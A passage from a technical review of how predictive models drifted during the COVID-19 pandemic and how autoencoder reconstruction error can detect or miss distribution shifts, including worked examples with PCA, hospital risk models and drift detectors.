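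Models could fail again after the lockdowns. In a test on US data, *LGB+* (2026) reports very large errors from random forests and ordinary boosted trees on unemployment and industrial production from 2022 onwards. It measures each model's error relative to that of a simple autoregressive benchmark, which forecasts a series from its own past values. The benchmark also failed on these two series. The ratio of the two errors can stay level, or even improve, while both models get worse, so a monitor that tracks only relative error could miss a shift that affects every model. The pandemic also changed which method was best. Kernel ridge regression, which forecasts from the similarity between present and past conditions, did poorly before the pandemic but was the strongest machine-learning method after it, particularly for inflation.

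Large forecasting models trained in advance on many time series had mixed results. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tested several on quarterly GDP. Errors peaked in the pandemic period, from 2020 to 2022, and in some cases doubled. Chronos and Moirai held up best, while TimeGPT-1 did badly. This resilience is hard to interpret because pretrained models may have been trained on pandemic data. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this was true of the pretrained models it compared.

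### Ranking customers and patients

A model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome can rank cases in the wrong order, or rank them correctly but get the probabilities wrong. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve, or AUC. For the airline model that predicted purchases of extras, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen customer who bought something had a higher score than a randomly chosen customer who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, outcomes predicted to have a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because halving every predicted probability would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged.

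The airline model's AUC fell from 75% to 50%, which means it ranked cases no better than chance. Garg and colleagues tracked the AUC from January 2020 to April 2021. During the pandemic, customers booked closer to departure, travelled alone more often and bought more one-way tickets, and the airline flew shorter routes. Some of the fall may be unrelated to the pandemic, because the 75% comes from training, on data from March to December 2019, rather than from a later reference period.

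*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a different kind of decline. It examined Care Assessment Needs, a logistic regression that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The model was trained on data from 2016 and went into use in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied its original coefficients to 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. They took one score per patient from the end of each year, flagged roughly the top 10% of patients, and checked what had happened to them by the following March.

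No measure changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By 2020, the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who were hospitalized or died, had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate had risen from 8.5% to 8.8%, which the study equates to 18,288 more patients flagged in error. But the model's sensitivity, the share of all bad outcomes it flagged, did not change notably.

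The study's published classification rates show why these measures moved differently. The number of correct flags can be written in two ways, as the flagged share times the positive predictive value or as the prevalence of the outcome times the sensitivity. Therefore

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / flagged share

The system flagged 9.99% of patients in both 2016 and 2020 because its cutoff is a percentile. The prevalence of the outcome fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level of 48.4%, the positive predictive value in 2020 would have been 0.484 × 2.97 / 9.99, or 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues do not report this result, which is calculated from the published figures, but it accounts for nearly all of the fall in positive predictive value. The lower prevalence also explains the extra false positives, because the system flags a tenth of patients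 however healthy they are, so fewer correct flags mean more incorrect ones.

The last two columns of the following table come from the same kind of calculation, so they differ slightly from the study's own estimates.

| Year of score | Average predicted risk | Actual rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
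| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 47.3% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 47.8% | 14.2% |

The model was well calibrated on average until 2018, but afterwards it overestimated risk by about a quarter. Kolla and colleagues found that its AUC stayed stable while its probabilities became unreliable for the patients with the highest predicted risk. They also found shifts in 19 inputs, mostly measures of how often patients used hospitals, clinics and laboratories. When they retrained the model on 2016 data without the shifted inputs, its performance declined just as much, which fits the explanation that the outcome had become rarer.

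The table also gives some reason to doubt that the pandemic was the main cause. The largest fall in positive predictive value came between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The 2019 scores date from the end of December, so the 90 days that followed ended in late March 2020 and were mostly over before the first US lockdowns. Something else may have lowered the recorded rate first. Kolla and colleagues mention better data and new diagnostic criteria as general reasons why prevalence can change. But they analyzed 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020 separately, which leaves out the change from 2018 to 2019, so their analyses don't explain the fall.

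Whatever the cause, the change affected how the health system judged its own care. One of its quality measures is based on the share of high-risk patients who receive a palliative care visit. Kolla and colleagues' version of that measure hardly moved, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but among the high-risk patients who had a visit, the share flagged in error rose from 61% to 69%.

The same pattern appeared within the pandemic. Castro, McCoy and Perlis had built a model of the risk of death for patients in hospital with COVID-19, using admissions to six hospitals between March and early June 2020. In *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* (2021), they applied it unchanged to 2,892 patients admitted to the same hospitals from then until January 2021. The AUC fell only from 0.85 to 0.83, but the positive predictive value fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Most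 of that drop is probably because deaths had fallen from 11.1% of patients to 5.8%. The model ranked patients under 50 by risk less reliably, with an AUC of 0.56, but only seven of them died, so that figure is very uncertain.

### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals often notice a problem with a model before anyone has measured its error. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports the number of alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.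 The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Part of that increase arose because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts, spread over the smaller number of patients, would have raised the daily share only to 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% came from additional alerts.

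Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct. COVID-19 can make patients severely ill, so many alerts may have identified people who needed urgent attention. The count shows that the model's scores had shifted and that staff had more alerts to handle, but it isn't evidence that the model had become less accurate. Even accurate alerts can be a problem when too few staff are available to respond, or when the hospital's procedures are designed for sepsis caused by bacteria.

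A sepsis model can remain stable during a pandemic. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, 2024) trained separate models of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury for two German hospitals. The training data ended in 2017 at one hospital and 2018 at the other, and the tests ran to 2021. None of the six models had a significant change in AUC between any two years. At the specialist heart and diabetes hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert stayed near 13%.

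At the other, a community hospital, the share rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while sepsis remained at about 1.7% of cases. The AUC barely changed, so anyone watching only that number would have missed a large increase in false alarms. The rise began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link it to patient records growing longer every year. They also found shifts in calibration for sepsis and delirium at this hospital. But when they weighed correct alerts against unnecessary ones, they found the models no less useful in any year at the thresholds that matter to doctors.

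A hospital tool in Amsterdam also seemed to stay accurate during the pandemic. It predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, ran it in the background of the hospital's records system from October 2021 to September 2022, on 3,035 emergency visits. About 11% of the patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the training data, and the hospital kept changing its treatment rules. The average AUC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 found in earlier tests. The average Brier score was 0.10, and both measures stayed within their control limits every month.

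This is good evidence against a collapse, but weaker evidence against a modest decline. An average month had around 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, and the monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Schinkel and colleagues also calculated the control limits from these same months, so a model that had already got worse by October 2021 could have stayed within them. They take the steady Brier score as a sign of good calibration, but a low Brier score is easy to get when only 13.4% of cultures are positive. A forecast of 13.4% for every patient would have scored 0.116, not far from 0.10.

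### What survived, and for how long

In most of the medical cases, the models still ranked patients correctly by risk, but their predicted probabilities became inaccurate. If hospitals become harder to get into and every patient's chance of admission falls by a fifth, the patients at highest risk are still the same people, so the AUC hardly changes, but every probability from a frozen model is now too high. A similar shift does raise the error of a demand or GDP forecast, because that error measures the level directly. A power demand forecast that is always 5% too high may still identify the busiest days correctly, but its operator buys too much power every day.

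A model's ordering of cases breaks down when the shift affects some cases much more than others. For example, if leisure travellers stop flying and business travellers don't, booking early may no longer predict very well who will buy extras. Something like this may have happened to the airline model, although Garg and colleagues' data can't confirm it. The change affecting the VA and COVID-19 mortality models was closer to uniform, at least for the population as a whole.

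The cases also differ in how long the error lasted. A frozen model's error should fall as the old pattern returns after a temporary shock, but after a lasting change it stays high until someone updates the model. The frozen French model partly recovered, but its error was still more than twice its earlier level in the last period. The data end on 7 June 2020, too soon to show a full recovery. The rebuilt GDP nowcast was still off by several points in 2022, long after the US economy had reopened.

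One temporary shock can also cause two bursts of error. If a series drops from 100 to 70 for one quarter and then returns to 100, a forecast that repeats the last value is wrong by 30 in the quarter of the drop and by 30 again in the next, when conditions are already back to normal. US GDP followed a similar pattern in 2020, with growth of −32.9% in one quarter and 33.1% in the next. In the GDP tests of *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, this type of forecast fell to the bottom of the rankings during the pandemic. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* found that conventional economic models made their large errors mainly in the second half of 2020, although it left March to June out of the comparison.

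A forecaster in April 2020 couldn't tell from the errors alone whether the change would last, and the right response depended on whether it would. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) cites Schorfheide and Song's finding that, shortly after the outbreak, forecasts were better when the model was estimated on pre-pandemic data. A few extreme months can distort a model's parameters long afterwards. But keeping the old parameters wasn't a lasting solution, because some of the changes persisted.

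## How reconstruction error responds to a shift

Reconstruction error can be computed without outcomes, but it is harder to interpret than a missed forecast. After a real shift it can rise or fall, depending on how the shift affects the relations between the variables.

### From raw readings to an error series

*Anomaly Detection using Autoencoders in High Performance Computing Systems* (Borghesi, Lombardi and colleagues, 2018) applies the whole procedure to D.A.V.I.D.E., a supercomputer in Bologna. The researchers gave each computing node its own autoencoder, which took in 166 measurements from that node, such as temperatures, fan speeds and power use, averaged over five minutes. The data covered 83 days in the spring of 2018. The machine ran normally on 66 of them, and on another 13 the researchers deliberately misconfigured some nodes by fixing their processors at the lowest or highest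 clock speed.

The 66 normal days served as the reference period. Borghesi and colleagues rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1, because a fan speed in the thousands would otherwise outweigh a temperature in the tens. The scaling constants should be frozen along with the model. If the utility rescaled each month's readings by that month's own average and spread, a month when demand had halved would look ordinary.

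They then trained on a random 80% of the normal data and computed the error on the other 20%. With the training error set to 1, the mean absolute error was 1.08 on the held-out normal data and 14.54 in the misconfigured periods. The error in an ordinary month would probably be higher than 1.08, because a random split puts readings taken five minutes apart in both the training and held-out sets.

To score new data, the analyst passes each input through the frozen autoencoder. For an input of d numbers, the mean squared reconstruction error is

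e(x) = (1/d) × Σ (x_j − x′_j)²

where x′_j is the rebuilt value of the j-th number. Some analysts leave out the 1/d and report the sum. They usually average e over a batch, such as a week, because single scores are noisy, although a longer batch delays the answer.

An average error can also hide a few badly reconstructed inputs. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of errors in each batch with a reference distribution. A detector in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares each batch with the one before it. It is meant to catch both incremental and abrupt changes, but a change in small enough steps would stay below any threshold.

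The reference errors have to be averaged in the same way as the new ones. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which monitors a forecaster of cloud-computing workloads, reports that in early trials the detector never raised an alarm when the baseline came from training data or used a different kind of average.

### Principal components and linear autoencoders

The simplest version of the method predates neural networks. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes data with the mean subtracted and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. An analyst who keeps p of the d directions replaces each observation with the nearest point in the p-dimensional subspace they span. If P is the matrix whose columns are the kept directions, each of length 1, then

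x′ = PPᵀx

and the summed squared error ‖x − x′‖² is the squared perpendicular distance from x to the subspace. Its average over the data used for the fit is the total variance in the discarded directions.

That makes it possible to say exactly how the error responds to a shift. Let v_j be the discarded directions and μ_Q the amount by which the mean has moved. For a frozen subspace, the expected error under the new distribution Q is

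E_Q‖X − X′‖² = Σ (Var_Q(v_jᵀX) + (v_jᵀμ_Q)²)

with the sum running over the discarded directions only. The error rises if the new data spread out more in those directions or if their mean moves that way, and it falls if the spread there shrinks. Movement inside the subspace has no effect.

A linear autoencoder has an encoder h = W₁x and a decoder x′ = W₂h. Every rebuilt point lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of W₂, which has at most p dimensions. The best encoder for a given decoder picks the nearest point in that subspace. Training therefore amounts to choosing a subspace, and the one with the smallest total squared distance to the data is the PCA subspace. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved this and showed that there are no worse local minima, since every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point.

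The weights need not match the principal components. Plaut (2018) explains in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that the numbers in the code can be correlated and come in no particular order. If the encoder mixes these numbers and the decoder unmixes them, the reconstruction stays the same. The error is therefore well defined even though a single code number may mean nothing by itself.

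Industrial engineers were charting this error decades ago. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) proposed tests on PCA residuals for single observations and for groups. Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, applied the idea to a DuPont reactor that made polymer in two-hour batches. Laboratory quality results took 12 hours or more, too late to adjust the next batch, so a score based on sensor readings alone was attractive. They charted each batch's position within the subspace and its distance from the subspace. Unusually large swings of a familiar kind move a batch within the subspace, while a new kind of fault moves it away from the subspace. In the same decade, neural network researchers began to use autoencoders for novelty detection. They trained them on examples of one class and treated a poorly reconstructed input as a sign that it came from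 outside that class.

### Two correlated variables

Suppose the utility tracks daily demand in a district of offices and a district of homes. It scales both to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. If r is positive, the direction of greatest variance is the one in which both rise together. Keeping only that component means rebuilding both variables as their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. Each is then off by half the difference between them, and the summed squared error is

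(x₁ − x₂)² / 2

The expected value of (x₁ − x₂)² is 1 + 1 − 2r, and the expected error is half of that, 1 − r. Baldi and Hornik's general formula gives the same answer, since the total variance is 2 and the kept component accounts for 1 + r of it.

In normal times r is 0.95 and the expected error is 0.05. Then a lockdown moves people from offices to homes, the districts stop moving together, and r drops to 0.5. The frozen model still rebuilds both as their average, and the expected error rises tenfold to 0.50. Each district may still have the same mean and variance, so a check on either one alone would find nothing. *Improving Real-Time Concept Drift Detection using a Hybrid Transformer-Autoencoder Framework* (2025) gives shuffled prices as an example of this kind of change. Shuffling keeps every price in the data but breaks its links to the other columns.

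Now suppose a long cold spell dominates demand everywhere, so r rises to 0.99 and the error falls to 0.01. This is also a regime change, and it may be the more dangerous one for a utility because peaks in the two districts no longer offset each other. A monitor that looks only for rising error would miss it, so the utility has to watch for changes in both directions.

A fall in error is harder to detect than a rise. If the data are normally distributed and r is 0.95, an error of 0.50 or more occurs on about 0.2% of days, so even one such day is suspicious. An error of 0.01 or less occurs on about a third of ordinary days, because the two districts often happen to agree. But the average error over 30 independent days has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so an average of 0.01 would be three standard deviations below the usual average.

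The error also depends on the variables' standard deviations. If both standard deviations double and r stays at 0.95, the error quadruples to 0.20. A drop in r to 0.80 with no change in the standard deviations would produce the same error. If the standard deviations double while r rises to 0.99, the two changes nearly cancel, and the error goes from 0.05 to 0.04.

### What a nonlinear autoencoder adds

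PCA uses only variances and correlations, and variables can be closely related without being correlated. Electricity demand, for example, is high on cold days because of heating and on hot days because of air conditioning. Let t be temperature, scaled to have a standard normal distribution, and let demand be (t² − 1)/√2, a U-shaped curve with variance 1. Temperature then determines demand completely, but their correlation is zero, and one principal component leaves an error of 1, half of the total variance. If the curve flipped, so that demand was highest in mild weather, the correlation would still be zero and the PCA error would still be 1.

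A nonlinear autoencoder can learn the curve. With temperature as its code, it would reconstruct both variables perfectly, and turning the curve upside down would raise its error from 0 to 4. Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, worked out the architecture this needs. The encoder must have a layer of nonlinear units before the code, and the decoder must have another after it. A network whose only hidden layer is the code itself can only squash a weighted sum of the inputs, and Kramer found that it often does no better than PCA.

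Nonlinear autoencoders can also handle data that fall into separate groups, such as working days and holidays. A straight line through both groups crosses the empty space between them, so a linear model gives a low error to a day halfway between the two. *Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA* (Japkowicz, Hanson and Gluck, 2000) showed that a nonlinear autoencoder can learn a separate region of low error for each group, with higher error between them.

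With a nonlinear network, the error may no longer be the shortest distance to the learned curve, because the rebuilt point need not be the closest one on the curve. Malthouse, in *Limitations of Nonlinear PCA as performed with Generic Neural Networks*, traces this to the encoder being a continuous function, which makes some errors larger than they need be. A flexible network can also memorise noise, so Kramer's rule of thumb is to shrink the network if its error on held-out data is at least twice its training error. A nonlinear network's error can also be close to zero even for points far from the training data.

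Choosing between autoencoders by their held-out error isn't safe either. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, built artificial data with a visible factor and a hidden one that depends on it but is uncorrelated with it. Their nonlinear autoencoder, with a single code unit, found both factors. A linear autoencoder missed the hidden factor but had lower reconstruction error on new data. An analyst who chose the model with the lower error could therefore miss a later change in the relation between the two factors.

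### A ratio built to fall

In stock markets, investors worry most about the case where error falls. Shares in different industries usually move partly independently, which is why spreading money among them reduces risk. In a sell-off they tend to drop together. Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Detecting Changes in Asset Co-Movement Using the Autoencoder Reconstruction Ratio*, designed a measure to detect this. For N assets with returns r(τ, n) and rebuilt returns r̄(τ, n), the ratio over a time interval is

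ARR = Σ Σ (r(τ, n) − r̄(τ, n))² / Σ Σ r(τ, n)²

with both sums running over the assets and the moments in the interval. A low value means that a few common factors explain most of the movement. The denominator deals with the problem of changing swings. In the two-variable example, the ratio is (1 − r)/2. When the swings doubled and r rose to 0.99, the raw error barely moved, but the ratio would drop from 0.025 to 0.005.

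The measure replaces the Absorption Ratio, which Kritzman and colleagues introduced in 2011 as the share of total variance captured by the largest principal components, with one component for every five assets. Lim and colleagues show that, under the assumptions of linear PCA, the new measure equals 1 minus the Absorption Ratio. This holds only if the components fit the current data, and those of a frozen autoencoder may not. If two assets that used to rise together began to move in perfect opposition, one component would still explain all the variance, and the Absorption Ratio would be 1. But a frozen model that reconstructs both assets as their average would have the highest possible error.

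The data were returns on 11 US sector indices for every second from December 2012 to March 2019. The autoencoder compressed the 11 returns and the time of day through a layer of 6 units to a code of 2 numbers, then rebuilt the returns through another layer of 6. To discourage memorising, Lim and colleagues randomly blanked out inputs and penalised large code values during training. They trained on data up to the end of 2014, tuned the settings on 2015 and tested on 2016 to 2019. On the test data the autoencoder explained 46.1% of the variation in returns, compared with 34.0% for PCA.

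Up to 2015, low values of the ratio coincided with high volatility and with larger falls from the market's previous peak. On a chart, the ratio also dips slightly before the sell-offs of August 2015 and early 2018. A stricter test added the ratio to forecasting models that already used past volatility, to see whether their forecasts for 2016 to 2019 improved. Lim and colleagues defined a crash as a return more than 1.5 standard deviations below its recent average. Each cell gives the result with the ratio, then without it.

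| Forecast and model | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility (R²), linear | 0.635, 0.626 | 0.496, 0.536 | 0.389, 0.431 | 0.579, 0.611 |
| Volatility (R²), boosted trees | 0.635, 0.627 | 0.554, 0.536 | 0.425, 0.434 | 0.399, 0.593 |
| Volatility (R²), neural network | 0.641, 0.631 | 0.571, 0.549 | 0.387, 0.426 | 0.527, 0.636 |
| Crash (AUC), linear | 0.598, 0.587 | 0.629, 0.570 | 0.585, 0.582 | 0.372, 0.333 |
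| Crash (AUC), boosted trees | 0.590, 0.567 | 0.562, 0.516 | 0.529, 0.465 | 0.605, 0.575 |
| Crash (AUC), neural network | 0.589, 0.588 | 0.564, 0.558 | 0.586, 0.540 | 0.423, 0.210 |

The ratio improved volatility forecasts five minutes ahead, but by only about 0.01. At one hour it improved the two nonlinear models and worsened the linear one. At a day and a week it worsened every volatility forecast, in one case by 0.19, which Lim and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. The crash forecasts all improved, but the largest gain raised a weekly AUC from 0.210 to 0.423, which is still worse than chance. So the ratio describes co-movement as it happens and slightly improves very short-term forecasts, but these results don't support using it as an early warning days ahead.

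### A detector that watches for rises

*Reconstruction-based unsupervised drift detection over multivariate streaming data* (Kaminskyi, Li and Müller, 2022) introduces AECDD, a detector based on the more usual assumption that a shift raises the error. Its autoencoder reconstructs short sequences rather than single readings. It trains on the first 75% of a stretch of past data, and its errors on the remaining 25% become the reference. New data arrive in fixed windows. For each variable, a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether the new errors tend to be larger than the reference errors, and a significant result for any variable raises the alarm. Because the test is one-sided, AECDD would not detect the kind of fall in error that Lim and colleagues were looking for.

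The artificial test data consisted of five sine waves, with periods from 100 to 300 steps, and one variable of pure noise. After 5,000 steps, three of the waves changed period, either abruptly or over 500 steps. The waves kept the same height, so each variable still covered the same range of values. A competing method, which trains a classifier to distinguish old data from new, almost never detected the change.

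In the main comparison, with 1,000 steps of past data and windows of 100, AECDD correctly classified 70.4% of observations as before or after the sudden change. The best of three rival methods reached 66.8%. Kaminskyi and colleagues report a precision of 1.000, meaning that every alarm was correct, but that can't be right because their false positive rates, averaged over many settings, range from 58% to 70%. With 4,000 normal and 5,000 changed observations to classify, the published accuracy and F1 score (0.790) match those of a detector that flagged everything after the change and about two-thirds of everything before it. About 65% of that detector's alarms would be correct. A detector that always raised the alarm would have an accuracy of 55.6%.

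With 2,000 steps of past data and the best settings, accuracy reached 98% or more, which implies false alarms on roughly 5% of normal data. Kaminskyi and colleagues chose those settings by their results on the same kind of artificial stream, so a real application would probably do worse. Still, because results improved with more data, the high false alarm rate probably has more to do with a short reference period than with autoencoders. With 1,000 steps, the reference errors came from only 250 steps, less than one cycle of the slowest wave. The five waves return to the same alignment only every 3,000 steps, so normal data kept producing combinations that were missing from the detector's past data.

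### Which variables changed

The total error is the sum of each variable's error, and these individual errors can help identify which variables changed. In the AECDD tests, the errors of an affected wave jumped after the change, while those of an unaffected variable stayed about the same. Process engineers call a chart of the individual errors a contribution plot.

Each variable's error can mislead because the variables share a code. With two districts, the model is always off by half the difference between them in both. If demand drops only in the offices, the errors of the two districts rise equally and don't show which one changed. A change in one variable is easier to locate when there are more of them. Suppose ten districts normally move together and the model rebuilds each as the average of all ten. If demand in one drops by 3 standard deviations, the average drops by 0.3. The expected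 squared error rises by 7.29 in that district and by 0.09 in each of the others. But if five of the ten drop together, all ten errors rise by 2.25, and they again don't show which districts changed.

Artelt, Malialis and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Unlearning of Concept Drift with Autoencoders*, used a simulated water network in which one of 32 pressure sensors goes wrong. They searched for a correction to the readings that would bring the reconstruction error back down, with a penalty for altering too many of them. They wanted to repair the data, but the readings that need correcting are also a clue to the fault. They left 62 of 200 simulated faults out of their summary because the correction had not lowered the error.

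### Code size, scaling and contaminated data

The size of the code sets how much variation the model can represent. If the utility kept both components in the two-district example, it would rebuild every day perfectly and the error would always be zero. If the code is too small, ordinary variation ends up in the error and hides the shift. Nomikos and MacGregor kept three components, which explained 57% of the variance in normal batches, and attributed most of the rest to noise. Their criteria gave conflicting results on whether two would have been enough. Kaminskyi and colleagues found that a larger code made AECDD worse in most settings.

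A penalty on hidden-unit activity can also restrict the network, without a narrow code. Borghesi and colleagues used a hidden layer of 1,660 units, ten times the number of inputs, with a penalty that kept most of the units' outputs near zero.

Criteria that measure how well a code describes normal data don't measure how well its error will reveal a shift. For example, the city's offices close every Christmas. A large code might use one of its numbers for that pattern, and the autoencoder would then reconstruct lockdown days, when offices are also closed, quite well. A smaller code with no room for a pattern that lasts one week a year would produce a large error on lockdown days.

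Scaling determines how much weight the model gives to reconstructing each variable. Suppose daily demand has a standard deviation of 2,000 megawatt-hours and temperature has one of 6 degrees. Demand then has about 110,000 times the variance of temperature, and a one-number code would represent almost only demand. If demand is measured in gigawatt-hours, temperature has nine times the variance of demand, and the code would mostly represent temperature. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation, as Nomikos and MacGregor did, removes the dependence on units. It also magnifies variables that hardly moved in the reference period, so a trivial recalibration of a steady sensor can dominate the total error. If variables are instead scaled to a range of 0 to 1, a single reading at ten times the usual maximum would squeeze all ordinary readings of that variable into the bottom tenth of the range.

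Training data that already contain the abnormal pattern can do more damage than either choice. In the two-district example, suppose that on 10% of training days the homes are *a* standard deviations above their usual level and the offices are *a* standard deviations below theirs. These days reduce the covariance between the districts from 0.95 to 0.95 − 0.09*a*². When *a* exceeds 3.25, the covariance is negative and the main component becomes the difference between the districts instead of their shared movement. The model then reconstructs the abnormal days well and the normal days badly.

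Nomikos and MacGregor saw a milder version of this at the reactor. They first fitted a model to all 55 batches on record, including the failures. Seven batches stood out, but only one because of its reconstruction error. The other six lay far from the rest within the subspace, which their own data had helped to shape, so a chart of the error alone would have missed them. After removing the seven and refitting the model, Nomikos and MacGregor found eight more unusual batches that the first model had not singled out. They ended up with 36 batches as their reference set.

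## Shifts that reconstruction error misses

Low reconstruction error doesn't prove that new data resemble the training data. Training lowers the error on the training data, but the usual procedure doesn't keep it high on all other data, so an autoencoder may reconstruct some very unusual inputs almost perfectly.

### Zero error far from the training data

For PCA and linear autoencoders, this is a mathematical certainty. Bouman and Heskes give the proof in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. A frozen PCA model rebuilds x as PPᵀx, where the columns of P are the kept directions. These have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. Choose any code c and let a = Pc, which is a point in the learned subspace. Its reconstruction is

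a′ = PPᵀPc = Pc = a

so its error is zero, whatever the value of c.

It remains to show that a can be far from the data. For any training point x with reconstruction x′, the line from x to x′ is at right angles to the subspace, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x − a‖² = ‖x − x′‖² + ‖x′ − a‖²

The last term grows without limit as the point *a* moves outwards through the subspace. The training set is finite, so *a* can be arbitrarily far from every training point and still have zero error. A fully trained linear autoencoder produces the same reconstructions as PCA, so the proof covers it too.

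The two-district model has a single component, along the direction (1, 1), so it rebuilds each district's demand as the average of both. If both districts are 100 standard deviations above their usual level, the model rebuilds the point (100, 100) exactly, so the error is zero. Such a reading almost certainly comes from a data fault, yet its error is below the 0.05 expected on an ordinary day. The point (2, −2) is far closer to the training data, but the model rebuilds it as (0, 0), with a squared error of 4 + 4 = 8.

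### Nonlinear networks

Many nonlinear autoencoders behave like linear ones outside the range of their training data. Their most common unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Moving further beyond the data may not switch any more units on or off, in which case the network acts as a fixed linear map. Bouman and Heskes prove that this can produce zero reconstruction error far from the training data when all the normal data lie on the diagonal. For more complicated data, they rely on experiments.

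In one set of experiments, small autoencoders compressed artificial two-dimensional data to a single number. A network with ReLU units, trained on a single cluster of points, reconstructed an area well outside the cluster almost perfectly, and better than much of the area inside it. A U-shaped dataset produced even larger areas like this. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for extreme inputs, avoided the problem with one cluster, but with two clusters, the error in a band between the clusters was lower than for many normal points.

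Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. They decoded a grid of codes into images and fed each image back into the network. One of these images didn't resemble any of the three digits, yet its error was only 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on any training image was 1.61.

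Bouman and Heskes built these images from the network's own decoder, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real shift would produce such inputs. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. A network may therefore be unsafe even if an earlier version passed a check. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching each trained network for well-reconstructed anomalies before relying on it.

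Ordinary images can cause the same failure. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and tested whether the missing digit had a higher error. When the missing digit was 1, the AUC was 0.131, so the unfamiliar 1s usually had a lower error than the familiar digits. For an autoencoder trained on small colour photographs, the AUC was 0.175 for pictures of house numbers and 0.006 for plain grey squares.

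Simple inputs are often easy to reconstruct even when they are new, and broken equipment can produce very simple data. If the meters in both districts stuck at their average readings, the reconstruction error would be zero every day, which is another reason to watch for falls in the error as well as rises.

### Larger swings in a familiar direction

A whole batch of data can also change without affecting the average error. In the two-district example, the shared movement has a variance of 1.95 and the difference between the districts has a variance of 0.05. Suppose more extreme weather quadruples the variance of the shared movement to 7.8 but doesn't change the variance of the difference. Each district's standard deviation nearly doubles, so the utility faces much higher peaks, but the expected error stays at 0.05. Lim and colleagues' ratio, which divides the error by the total variation,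 would fall from 0.025 to 0.006.

Heyden, Fouché and colleagues base the detector in *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2023) on the hypothesis that a change in the distribution changes the average reconstruction error. They recognise that the method works only for changes that do so. On ten data streams, the detector beat its best competitor by up to 20% on average in F1 score, which accounts for both missed changes and false alarms. The hypothesis can therefore be useful in practice, though the two-district example shows that it isn't always true.

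An autoencoder that scores each day separately also gives the same errors if the same days arrive in a different order.

### Changes that leave the inputs alone

No improvement to an autoencoder can reveal a pure concept shift. Suppose a bank uses borrowers' income, debts and age to predict whether they will repay. Rents then rise, and people with the same recorded figures default more often. If the mix of applicants hasn't changed, anything the bank calculates from their applications with a frozen model will have the same distribution as before, including the reconstruction errors, the codes and the repayment model's predictions. Collecting more applications therefore won't help the bank detect the shift.

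Heyden and colleagues call detectors that monitor only inputs "unsupervised", and describe their own detector that way. Supervised detectors track the relation between inputs and outcomes, so they need outcome data. A change in that relation may come with a change in the inputs. For example, higher rents might also lead more people to apply for loans. But an unsupervised detector can detect only the change in the inputs, which may be small or absent.

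### Measuring distance in the code

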